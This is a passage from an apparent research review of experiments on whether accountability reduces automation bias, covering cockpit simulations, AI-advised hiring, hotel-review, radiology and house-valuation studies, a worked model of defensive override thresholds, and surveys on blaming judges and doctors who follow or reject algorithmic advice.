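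Alternatively, *b*, the effect of felt accountability on checking, may have been small, and pilots who felt accountable may have checked more only because they were careful people. Researchers could find out by measuring felt accountability in both the instructed and uninstructed groups. If the instruction raised felt accountability but not checking, this second explanation would be right.

The earlier publications from the same programme rely on the same kind of evidence. *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994) marks the start of the accountability work, but it is a single page in the proceedings of a human factors conference and too short to provide strong evidence. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two parallel experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots.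 In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made significantly fewer errors.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise presented results from two groups of participants and compared people by whether they felt accountable. Their title is stronger than this comparison supports. Both 1996 papers give their main results by whether participants felt accountable, so it is hard to tell from them whether the researchers' instructions had any effect.

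These papers have many of the same authors, appeared within two years of the 1998 pilot study, and describe very similar designs. They probably share participants with it, and perhaps with each other. A reader who counts four or five publications in favour of accountability may be counting the same pilots more than once. The 2000 student experiment therefore remains the strongest evidence that imposed accountability reduces automation bias in a simulated cockpit.

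### A second crew member

Accountability to an interviewer and sharing the work with a colleague are both social remedies for automation bias, and organisations often combine them by requiring two people to sign off on an important decision. Skitka had some reason to doubt that a second person would help. She cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

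In Skitka's comparison of two-person crews with individuals, a second crew member made no significant difference to either type of error. In each pair, one randomly chosen member acted as pilot, doing the tracking and pressing all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The researchers told both members that they were responsible for monitoring the system. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

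The second person contributed much less than an equally good, independent monitor would have. A participant who misses 1.85 of six events has about a 31% chance of missing any one of them. If two people watched equally well and independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. A crew would then miss about 0.6 of the six events, roughly 1.3 fewer than an individual. Given how much participants varied, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit of perhaps half an event.

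The co-pilots' arithmetic may explain part of this result, since a person doing multiplication is not really a second watcher. Some events may also have been harder to notice than others, so both crew members would tend to miss the same ones. Skitka's experiment cannot separate these explanations from the possibility that each person relied on the other. It also did not make either crew member accountable to anyone outside the crew, so it tested the effect of sharing responsibility, not the effect of having two people answer for the same decision.

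NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion study with professional pilots in two-person crews, and automation bias persisted there too. The study shows that a trained colleague does not eliminate the bias, but because no pilots flew alone for comparison, it cannot show whether one reduces it. In an organisation, a second signature on an automated decision looks like an independent check even when the second person has looked only at the first signature.

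### Combat identification with an unreliable aid

Few researchers outside Skitka and Mosier's group have tested accountability with automated aids. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates do a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Mistakes could mean firing on one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. Only some participants were held accountable for their performance. Participants with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

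The difference between the groups could have disappeared among accountable participants for two reasons. The more natural explanation is that they followed the worse aid less readily. Someone who always accepted its advice would be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the better aid, and participants could narrow that gap by examining the images. However, accountability may instead have made participants with the 80% aid overrule it too often, raising their errors towards those of the other group. Only the first change would be an improvement.

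The reliability of the aids limits how far the experiment's results apply to most automated systems. When an aid is wrong four times in ten, users are often reminded to be careful and have little to lose by ignoring it. With the cockpit aid that was right 94% of the time, a person could check several prompts in a row and find no errors, which made checking much less rewarding. The sample was also small, with 52 participants across two levels of reliability and two of accountability. If each person took part under only one combination, there were about 13 in each.

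### Sharing resources with an automated partner

The newest experiment in this line used a hospital scheduling game instead of a simulated cockpit. León, Chiou and Wilkins published it in 2021 as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, and Wilkins's 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes it more fully. Wilkins argues that in the earlier experiments a researcher was present as an authority figure, and that people tend to comply with authority figures. Reviewers at work don't have an authority figure beside them all day, so he wanted to know whether accountability would still have an effect if participants only read about it.

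Each participant ran one hospital while a computer agent ran another. Both had to treat as many patients as possible with a limited number of doctors, nurses and surgeons, and each patient treated was worth one point. The participant could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff in return according to how much it had received. The heavy workload switched between the hospitals every four minutes during the 16-minute game, so one waiting room was full while the other was quiet.

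Half of the participants saw a line in their training slides saying that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had prevented the computer from collecting data, and a disconnected drive lay beside it to make the story convincing. Wilkins removed one participant because of a recording fault, leaving 20 people in each group.

| Average result | Accountable | Not accountable |
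|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Participant's own score | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Agent's score | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Combined score | 137.55 | 135.8 |
| Felt prepared to justify decisions (out of 7) | 5.55 | 5.95 |

The accountable participants lent about 50% more staff than the others. As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients and the participants' own hospitals treated fewer. The combined score, which best measures how well participant and agent worked together, rose by less than two points, which was not statistically significant.

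Wilkins's measure of accountability did not work as he expected. He asked participants how prepared they felt to justify their decisions to an interviewer, assuming that accountable people would feel more prepared. The accountable participants reported feeling slightly less prepared, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The question may measure confidence instead, since a person who really expects an interview could well feel less ready for it than someone imagining one. Ratings of mental demand and effort were about the same in both groups, so there is no sign that the accountable group worked harder.

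Although this game involves automation, it cannot test for automation bias, because the agent made no recommendations that players could wrongly follow or check against evidence. The experiment does show that a single line on a slide can change behaviour for 16 minutes with no authority figure in the room. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, because most of the experiments are short. For a reviewer who learns on her first day that an auditor may question her decisions, the effect would have to last through months of approvals.

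Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people's use of automation, the 2000 student experiment and the one by Shah and Bliss, and described both as evidence that accountability reduces errors. That count leaves out the pilots on whom imposed accountability had no significant effect, although of all the participants in these experiments, they are the most like people who review automated output for a living.

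## Experiments on accountability and algorithmic or AI advice

People who receive advice from a formula or an AI system often can't check it against a source as reliable as the engine gauges a pilot can use to check a fire warning. They may have to accept or reject a prediction that a student will win honours, or that a hotel review is fake, using information that leaves the answer uncertain. Expecting to answer for the decision might make them think harder without making them any better at spotting wrong advice.

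Researchers have also used very different methods to make people accountable or raise the stakes. They have paid people for correct answers, reminded them of a legal duty, asked them to imagine filling in a loan form, and told radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. Unlike the students in the cockpit experiments, most of these participants did not expect to explain a decision to anyone.

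### Overruling a good formula

*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn for doing well. Pay often improved performance, but in a few studies it reduced it. One of these was *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), in which participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted whether each had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Participants who were not paid for performance mostly used the formula and got 66% of predictions right, while those who earned ten cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

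Anyone who always followed the formula would have got about 70% of predictions right. Because each prediction was a yes or a no, every departure from the formula either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Wrong departures must therefore have outnumbered corrections by about 4 in every 100 predictions among the unpaid participants and about 7 in every 100 among the paid ones. Overruling the formula at random in 10% and 17.5% of cases, respectively, would produce the same scores.

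Overruling advice on a yes-or-no question improves accuracy only if the advice is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules. If a formula is wrong 30% of the time, errors have to be somewhat more common among those cases than they are overall. If a system is wrong 6% of the time, like Skitka's cockpit aid, errors have to be more than eight times as common. A pilot who can see the gauges may easily pick out such cases, but a person looking at the same grades the formula used probably can't.

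Camerer and Hogarth explain the result in terms of effort. Paying people helps when they respond by trying harder and when trying harder improves the outcome, as in memory and clerical tasks. But simple formulas often predict better than experts in fields such as medicine and graduate admissions, and people who try harder in those fields tend to add their own judgment to the formula or ignore the formula. The same thing could easily happen to a reviewer who wants to show an auditor that she did not just accept the computer's answer.

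This is limited evidence about accountability because participants could earn money but did not have to justify their predictions. The difference of three percentage points amounts to less than one prediction per person, and nobody measured effort directly. Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the studies in which pay did harm to be controversial.

Ashton (1990), *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, comes closer to accountability. Its subtitle refers to "paradoxical effects of incentives, feedback, and justification", and participants predicted bond ratings, which measure how likely a borrower is to repay. According to Camerer and Hogarth, Ashton's comparison of paid and unpaid participants gave the same result as the honours study. Their review is about pay, so it does not describe what happened when participants had to justify their predictions. The two studies make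 it plausible that accountability can reduce the use of good advice, but the supporting figures are for the effects of payment.

### A reminder of legal responsibility

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested the kind of instruction an employer might give. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to imagine being human resources professionals. For each of two jobs, participants had ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

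The dashboard contained three planted errors per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the person's academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's own pages. As a direct measure of verification, the software recorded how long participants spent on each level of the dashboard, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited.

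The experiment combined three sets of instructions with two versions of the dashboard. One group received basic information, and another also received a warning that similar systems make errors. The third, the responsibility group, read that the European Union's data protection law gives applicants a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing. Its members also read that they had to verify the dashboard's ratings, were responsible for the selection, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Half of each group saw a single percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

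Kupfer and colleagues call this a responsibility instruction, but the promised questions also made it a form of accountability. The researchers never asked those questions, and they told participants at the end that they would not have to justify anything.

The instruction had no clear effect on checking. In the first task, the responsibility group opened an average of 10.5 of the most detailed pages about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the group given basic information. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about four fewer pages to about eight more, so the instruction might have nearly halved or nearly doubled checking. In the second task, the averages were 9.9 and 8.4. Out of five applicants chosen in the first task, an average of 4.16 were suitable in the responsibility group and 4.10 in the basic group. In the second task, the averages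 were 4.19 and 4.46. Neither difference was significant.

Participants in the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. But only their instructions mentioned that law, so they may have recognised the reason from what they had read. An employer who relied on a survey would conclude that the instruction had worked, although the log of pages and clicks gives little support for that.

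Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect. One is that people in experiments expect the researchers to evaluate them anyway, as Skitka's team had also found. The other is that people do better when they are held accountable for the process rather than the outcome. The second explanation fits poorly because participants were told they would be asked about their reasoning, which is process accountability.

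A simpler possibility is that the experiment was too small. The researchers planned their sample to detect differences of 0.4 standard deviations, but a comparison between two groups of about 30 people would miss a difference of that size roughly two times in three. The warning about errors led people to open more pages, so the software could detect a large change in checking. But the extra checking did not improve their selections, perhaps because every group already scored above four out of five.

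The score for correct selections cannot separate commission errors from wrong rejections. Exactly five of the ten applicants were suitable and participants had to choose five, so each unsuitable applicant they accepted pushed out a suitable one. A participant could lose a point by believing a rating that was too high or by distrusting one that was right. The main result in favor of checking is that people who opened more applicant pages tended to choose better, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49, though more careful people may do both. Participants were able to check in this task, but telling them they were responsible did not clearly make them check more.

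### The threat of losing a bonus

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, came closer to counting the two errors separately. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had 85 participants in their first experiment after excluding poor responses. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw a computer model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The model was right 86% of the time on a larger set of reviews, but they chose the 16 so that it was wrong on about half. They did not tell participants how accurate the model was or whether their answers were correct.

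Some participants expected a fixed payment, while others were told that mistakes would reduce their bonus. Each wrong answer would take 80 cents from a possible $2 in eight high-stakes reviews, and 10 cents from a possible $1 in eight low-stakes reviews. These losses were only threatened. Everyone received the same bonus for the task, and nobody had to explain an answer.

Participants answered before and after seeing the model's prediction. Haduong and Smith could therefore see whether participants whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct prediction or wrongly rejected it, and whether those whose first answer was right kept it or made a commission error by following a wrong prediction.

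With high stakes, participants were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to correct advice, so they wrongly rejected advice less often, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. With low stakes, they were worse than those on fixed pay at resisting wrong advice and not clearly more likely to take correct advice. The threat therefore did not reduce commission errors relative to fixed pay. The abstract reports that people correctly discounted poor advice more often when the stakes were higher, but this compares the same participants' high-stakes and low-stakes reviews, and they did worse than the fixed-pay group on the low-stakes ones.

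All of these differences were tiny. Haduong and Smith measured them with a correlation on which 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means no overlap, and the significant ones were about 0.02. With 85 participants, differences that small can be significant only if the test counts individual judgments rather than people. One person's judgments are not independent of each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than the published p-values suggest.

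The threat also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was 49% with it and 48% without it, about what random guessing would achieve. Participants who faced a threat changed more of their answers after seeing the model's prediction (16.3% against 11.6%), but they seem to have been unable to tell which predictions were correct. Since the model was right only about half the time, relying on it more brought little gain. If it had been right 86% of the time, the same shift would probably have raised accuracy, and the threat would have appeared to work even though participants were no better at recognising mistakes.

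Haduong and Smith repeated the experiment with 76 new participants and highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction. With the highlighting, people with high stakes were no longer significantly more likely to take correct advice than people on fixed pay. Those with low stakes were again significantly worse at resisting wrong advice. The researchers suspect that the highlighting was too persuasive, even though it sometimes marked words as ordinary as "is".

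Payment led participants in the honours experiment to abandon a formula, whereas the threat to the bonus in this one led participants to follow a computer model slightly more. One possible reason is that people under pressure rely on whichever source they trust more. Anyone can form a view about whether a student with good grades won honours, but several of Haduong and Smith's participants admitted to guessing, and some described AI as trustworthy. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

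Responsibility may also worsen professionals' choices. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey by Gazit and colleagues in which managers' sense of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate use of AI advice. The managers had real responsibilities, but they only reported what they would do.

### Algorithms as objective advisers

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) compares two decisions that differ in how likely someone else is to question them. 410 Mechanical Turk workers were asked to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the figure for a business loan application, which a lender would read, and others needed it to decide whether to sell. Participants saw photographs, details of the house and prices of similar properties, and gave an estimate. They then received advice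 from either an online algorithm or a human estate agent and gave a final estimate.

The researchers measured weight on advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's figure that the person moved. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. When participants had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave its advice an average weight of 0.72 for the loan application and 0.53 for the decision to sell. At those weights, someone who first estimated $300,000 and saw an algorithmic estimate of $282,000 would settle on about $287,000 for the loan application and $290,500 for the decision to sell.

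The loan form made people rely more on the algorithm, but that does not mean they relied on it better. Every participant received advice exactly 6% below their own estimate, so the advice contained no information about the house, and the experiment had no correct answer against which to count commission errors or wrong rejections. It measured how far people moved their estimates but did not measure how closely they looked at the evidence.

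The kind of decision seems to have mattered only when the adviser was an algorithm. Without accuracy information, the human agent's advice had a weight of 0.58 for the loan application and, judging from the averages that Aghazadeh and colleagues report, about 0.57 for the decision to sell. The extra reliance on the algorithm might be caution, since a borrower who overstates a value could get into trouble and the advice always pointed lower, but caution should have made people follow the human agent more as well.

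They suggest that people see algorithms as objective and value objectivity when others will review their decision. In a follow-up experiment, participants given the goal of being objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than those given the goal of being accurate. If that preference carries over to work, an accountable reviewer may follow an automated output because it looks impartial to an outsider, even when she has no better reason to believe it.

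Other evidence in the experiment suggests some caution about this explanation. The researchers had not specifically predicted the difference between 0.72 and 0.53, and it shrank to 0.70 against 0.65 when participants learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate. The accountable group was only slightly more concerned about being able to justify the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale). Accountability in this study meant imagining a loan application that no lender would read, with no real loan at stake.

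### Keeping the AI's result on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested professionals on work much closer to their own. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. Each time, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from AI, but the researchers had written the results and made 12 of them wrong.

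Before one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would not be saved, and before two others, that they would be. In one of the sessions with saved results, the program also drew a box around any suspicious area. The researchers analysed data from five of the six radiologists, excluding one who doubted the cover story and did not notice the instructions about saving. The table compares the three sessions without boxes and covers only the 12 cases the AI got wrong.

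| Error | No AI | AI result not saved | AI result saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients sent for a scan (8 cases) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Patients with cancer not sent for a scan (4 cases) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The wrong AI results had a large effect whether or not the radiologists expected the researchers to save them. Saving the results increased unnecessary scans by a further 5.5 percentage points, while the increase in missed cancers was not statistically significant. In each session, the five radiologists made 40 decisions on the eight healthy patients and 20 on the four with cancer, so the differences amount to about two unnecessary scans and one missed cancer. One radiologist having a bad day could produce changes of that size. Brown University's student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, reported in *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*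 (2023) that saving the results led to more errors of both kinds, which is more than the statistics support.

Bernstein and colleagues expected this result because a saved AI result leaves a record of any disagreement, including when a radiologist overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong. They assumed that agreeing is safer if a lawyer later obtains the record, but they did not ask the radiologists about their reasons. Because the radiologists knew that this was research and that no patient would sue, real records could have a stronger effect, but the experiment cannot show how much stronger.

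The radiologists were accountable in another sense in every session, because the researchers had told them that two colleagues, one a senior chest radiologist, would compare their performance with that of the others. No comparison took place, but those who expected one still followed the AI on most of the eight healthy patients it wrongly called abnormal. Expecting this evaluation did not prevent commission errors, and a record that exposed disagreement may have added to them. Because every participant expected evaluation, the study cannot show whether they would have made even more errors without it.

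The boxes that the AI drew around suspicious areas seem to have reduced missed cancers more than deleting the record did. With the AI's results saved, the share of cancers missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when boxes were added to the images it called abnormal. This is odd because the four missed cancers were on images that the AI called normal, which had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other images, leaving them more attention for these. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped.

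The main article compares saved and deleted results only for the AI's wrong answers. For the 78 correct ones, it reports that the radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it, and leaves the details to a supplement. The effect on correct answers also matters when deciding whether to keep AI results on file. If a record makes radiologists more reluctant to disagree with the AI, they should also reject fewer of its correct answers, and a hospital with a good system might gain more from that than it loses when the AI is wrong.

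### What each study can say about the two errors

These studies are hard to combine because they manipulated different things and often did not count commission errors and wrong rejections separately. Both error columns in the table below compare people who received the manipulation with people who did not.

| Study | What "accountability" meant | Share of wrong advice | Commission errors | Wrong rejections |
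|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and colleagues | Payment for correct predictions | 30% | Not separated | Not separated, but accuracy fell as people abandoned the formula |
| Kupfer and colleagues | An instruction and a promise of questions that never came | 3 of 10 ratings | Not separated, with no effect on correct selections | Not separated, with no effect on correct selections |
| Haduong and Smith, high stakes | A threat to a bonus | About half | No change | Slightly fewer |
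| Haduong and Smith, low stakes | A smaller threat to a bonus | About half | Slightly more | No clear change |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | An imagined loan application | No correct answer | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Bernstein and colleagues | A record of the AI's result | 12 of 90 results | More unnecessary scans, no clear change in missed cancers | Not in the main article |

None of these studies found that accountability reduced commission errors. Their results don't contradict the student cockpit experiment, because most participants in these studies expected no interview and had no reliable source to check. Kupfer's responsibility group had a way to check and was told to expect questions, so its result is the most direct challenge to the cockpit finding. But the groups were small, and the interval around the result includes effects large enough to be useful.

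### Unfinished tests

An overall error rate can also hide selective adherence, where people sometimes follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches their stereotypes about a group. A caseworker might accept a wrong fraud warning about an immigrant but question the same warning about someone else, and her overall commission rate would still look ordinary. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to test whether accountability reduces this in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*. They had found selective adherence in an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants, and planned to repeat the experiment with some participants told before they decided that they would be held accountable. Their conference abstract reports no results, and they do not seem to have published any since.

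A trial at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore should separate some factors that other researchers have combined. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered a plan to have online participants forecast product demand with an AI tool. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that a separate analytics team is. A second experiment separately tests who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool's output. Each experiment should have about 400 participants, in five groups of about 80.

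The main outcome is weight on advice, but Dharanikota and Ilango will also measure forecast error to see whether people who rely more on the tool forecast more accurately. The first experiment may be hard to interpret because participants who hear that the analytics team is responsible for monitoring and correcting the AI may think the tool is more reliable as well as feel less answerable for it. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date in December 2027.

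### What paid online samples can show about professionals

Experiments with paid online workers work well for testing whether a change in wording or payment affects the average person. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people and assign them to groups at random, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the manipulation. With samples this large, they can also detect effects that they would miss in a study of five radiologists. An online sample is therefore suitable for testing whether mentioning a loan application changes how ordinary people use an algorithm's advice.

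Such a sample is much weaker evidence about whether accountability makes professionals check, because checking depends on knowledge. Extra motivation doesn't help an online worker who cannot recognise a fake review, but a claims assessor who looks again at a repair bill may notice that the price is wrong. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of how people use AI assistance and identified too little testing with the intended users as one of the field's main problems. They also report that experts rely less than others on explanations of individual recommendations, because experts can judge the underlying data themselves. But the studies they reviewed had conflicting findings on whether experts show automation bias, so we cannot assume that expertise solves the problem.

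Online workers may also feel more accountable at the start of an experiment than researchers intend. Mechanical Turk records how much of a worker's past work clients have approved, which researchers use to choose participants. Aghazadeh and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 99% on more than 500 tasks. These workers have good reason to care what a client thinks even before they read about a lender. Camerer and Hogarth noticed that introducing performance pay changes behaviour more often than increasing it does. If accountability works similarly, adding a little more might have little effect on online workers, as may have happened with the airline pilots.

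The consequences also differ. A worker who loses a $2 bonus loses little and never meets the client again, whereas a radiologist may have to explain a missed cancer to a patient, a colleague or a court, and may remember it for years. These larger pressures also push people in different directions, so it isn't safe to assume that professionals would respond in the same way, only more strongly. The experimental tasks were also short. The house valuation took seven minutes on average and the hotel reviews about half an hour, which is too little time for anyone to get used to the system or stop believing that someone will read their answers.

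Researchers usually remove careless participants before analysing the results, which is a problem when they are studying carelessness. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because people failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to write their answers. Kupfer and colleagues, whose participants worked in a university computer room, removed four people who had finished both tasks unusually quickly. Some of those four may have simply accepted the dashboard's ratings, which is the behaviour the experiment was meant to study. Removing such people gives cleaner data but leaves the participants who need accountability least. An experiment meant to guide employers would have to include them, because employers can't drop their fastest and least careful reviewers from the results.

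## Blame and defensive decisions by reviewers

Bernstein and colleagues suspected that their radiologists agreed with saved AI results because a lawyer could later use a recorded disagreement against them. If so, the radiologists were making defensive decisions. People make a defensive decision because it is easiest to justify or least likely to attract blame, not because they think it is best. Like agreeing with an audience whose views one knows, it is a way of coping with having to answer to others, but the reviewer only needs to know which mistake would get her into more trouble.

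Fear of blame could lead a reviewer to approve an output she doubts, reject one that is probably right, pass the case to a supervisor, or write a careful note in the file. She can do any of these without verifying the output, so accountability can change her decisions and paperwork even if she checks no more than before.

### How penalties change the decision to override

A small calculation shows how penalties might affect the insurance reviewer. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from any study.

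Suppose a reviewer who follows a wrong output receives an amount of blame F, which covers everything she would dislike about being blamed, such as a bad appraisal. A mistaken override brings her 3F, perhaps because she can point to the program's recommendation when she follows it but must defend an override alone. If she thinks the output has a probability p of being wrong, her expected blame is p × F for following it and (1 − p) × 3F for overriding it. These are equal when p is 0.75, so a reviewer who minimises her own blame overrides only when she is more than 75% sure that the output is wrong.

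If a reviewer is 60% sure the output is wrong, her expected blame is 0.6F for following it and 1.2F for overriding it, so she approves a decision she believes is probably wrong. She makes this commission error even though she has looked at the evidence and believes it, and she may have read the whole file. Other commission errors happen because reviewers don't look at the evidence or don't believe it.

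If the penalties were reversed, with 3F for following a wrong output and F for a mistaken override, the reviewer's threshold for overriding would fall to 25%. If she is 30% sure that the output is wrong, her expected penalty is 0.9F for following it and 0.7F for overriding it, so she rejects an output that she thinks is probably right. She would make fewer commission errors but wrongly reject more outputs.

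In general, the threshold is the blame for a mistaken override divided by the sum of that blame and the blame for following a wrong output. The last row of the table assumes that a reviewer can halve the blame for following a wrong output by adding a stock note that she reviewed the file.

| Cost of following a wrong output | Cost of a mistaken override | Overrides when more than this sure the output is wrong |
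|---|---|---|
| F | 3F | 75% |
| F | F | 50% |
| 3F | F | 25% |
| F/2, with a stock note | 3F | 86% |

The note makes her less willing to override, even though she can write it without opening the file.

Escalation has a similar effect. Suppose the original penalties apply, but she can also pass a claim to her supervisor, and the time and annoyance this takes are as bad for her as a penalty of half of F. She would approve when she puts the chance that the output is wrong below 50%, escalate between 50% and 83%, and override only above 83%. Escalation helps if the supervisor examines the claim, but otherwise it only moves the decision to someone who knows less about it.

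Unequal penalties are sometimes justified. If a wrong override really does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, reviewers should override only when they are at least 75% sure the recommendation is wrong. Defensive decisions do damage when the penalties are out of proportion to the harms, which is often the case because people only get blamed for mistakes that come to light. Claimants will complain if the company wrongly refuses their claims, but not if it wrongly pays them. A judge may end up in the newspaper if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside.

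Penalties also affect how much checking is worth to her. If the program is wrong 6% of the time, like Skitka's cockpit aid, a perfect check can reduce her expected penalty by at most 0.06F per claim under the original penalties and 0.18F under the reversed ones. Heavier blame for following wrong outputs therefore gives her more reason to check, but also more reason to override on a weak suspicion. A reviewer who never checks would still approve everything under either set of penalties. She would do better by rejecting everything only if the penalty for following a wrong output were about 16 times the penalty for a mistaken override.

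### Blaming judges who use algorithms

Whether reviewers protect themselves by following an automated recommendation or by overriding it depends on which mistake other people blame more, and many writers have assumed they know which one that is. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote an argument by the legal scholar Surden that judges have good reason not to override an automated risk score. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score who then commits a crime, critics can point to the score she ignored, whereas a judge who adopts the recommendation can cite it in her defence.

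Ozer and colleagues tested this in two survey experiments, registering their predictions before looking at the data. In the first, two nationally representative US samples of 923 and 1,842 people read about a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge granted probation and the driver then killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. Some people read that the judge decided alone, and others that a computer algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised either probation or prison. Everyone then rated how much they blamed the judge.

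The researchers expected respondents to blame a judge less for agreeing with the algorithm and more for ignoring it. But respondents blamed the judge more in both cases than they blamed a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale for agreeing and 6% for disagreeing. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing was not significant, and neither was the difference between the algorithm and the probation officer. Respondents did blame the algorithm for bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Ozer and colleagues call the effects small and report that they did not change how likely respondents were to vote for the judge.

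In the second experiment, 1,423 people read only the versions in which the judge decided alone or had an algorithm's advice. The effects were in the same direction but smaller and no longer significant. When the judge rejected the advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. This helps explain the weak average effect, since most respondents did not trust experts enough to blame the judge for disagreeing.

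The experiment also suggested why agreeing with the algorithm did not protect the judge. Some respondents thought that a judge who agreed had given up part of the job, and they blamed the judge more. One wrote that judges "hold the office". The researchers estimated that this belief accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for agreeing. They acknowledge that the estimate is fragile, and the total effect of agreeing on blame was not statistically significant in this sample.

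These results count against the idea that an algorithm reliably shields a judge from public blame, but only for mistakes of leniency, the only kind the judge made in any version. Nobody read about a judge who jailed a harmless person on an algorithm's advice, which is the mistake a judge risks by deferring to a high risk score.

### Blaming doctors who reject AI advice

People judging doctors have been less forgiving of disagreement with AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a 2020 survey that asked US adults about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. After exclusions, 1,356 participants rated from 1 to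 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less risk of liability.

In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 people in the United States and extended it to 1,358 members of the German public (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table rearranges the published ratings by the dose the patient received, so each pair of columns compares doctors who gave the same treatment.

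| Sample | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The article gives the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.

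In the 2020 sample, doctors scored 1.22 points higher when the AI system agreed with their dose than when they gave the same dose against its advice, whichever dose it was. In the newer US sample, the difference was 0.42 points, again for both doses. The samples were surveyed three years apart and answered slightly different questions, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. Still, agreeing with AI seems to protect doctors much less than the first study suggested.

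In all four samples, rejecting advice to give the standard dose received the worst ratings. A doctor who did so went against both normal practice and the AI. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, its advice conflicted with normal practice, and Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting the advice received equivalent ratings. "Equivalent" here means that any difference was smaller than a medium-sized effect, so modest differences are still possible.

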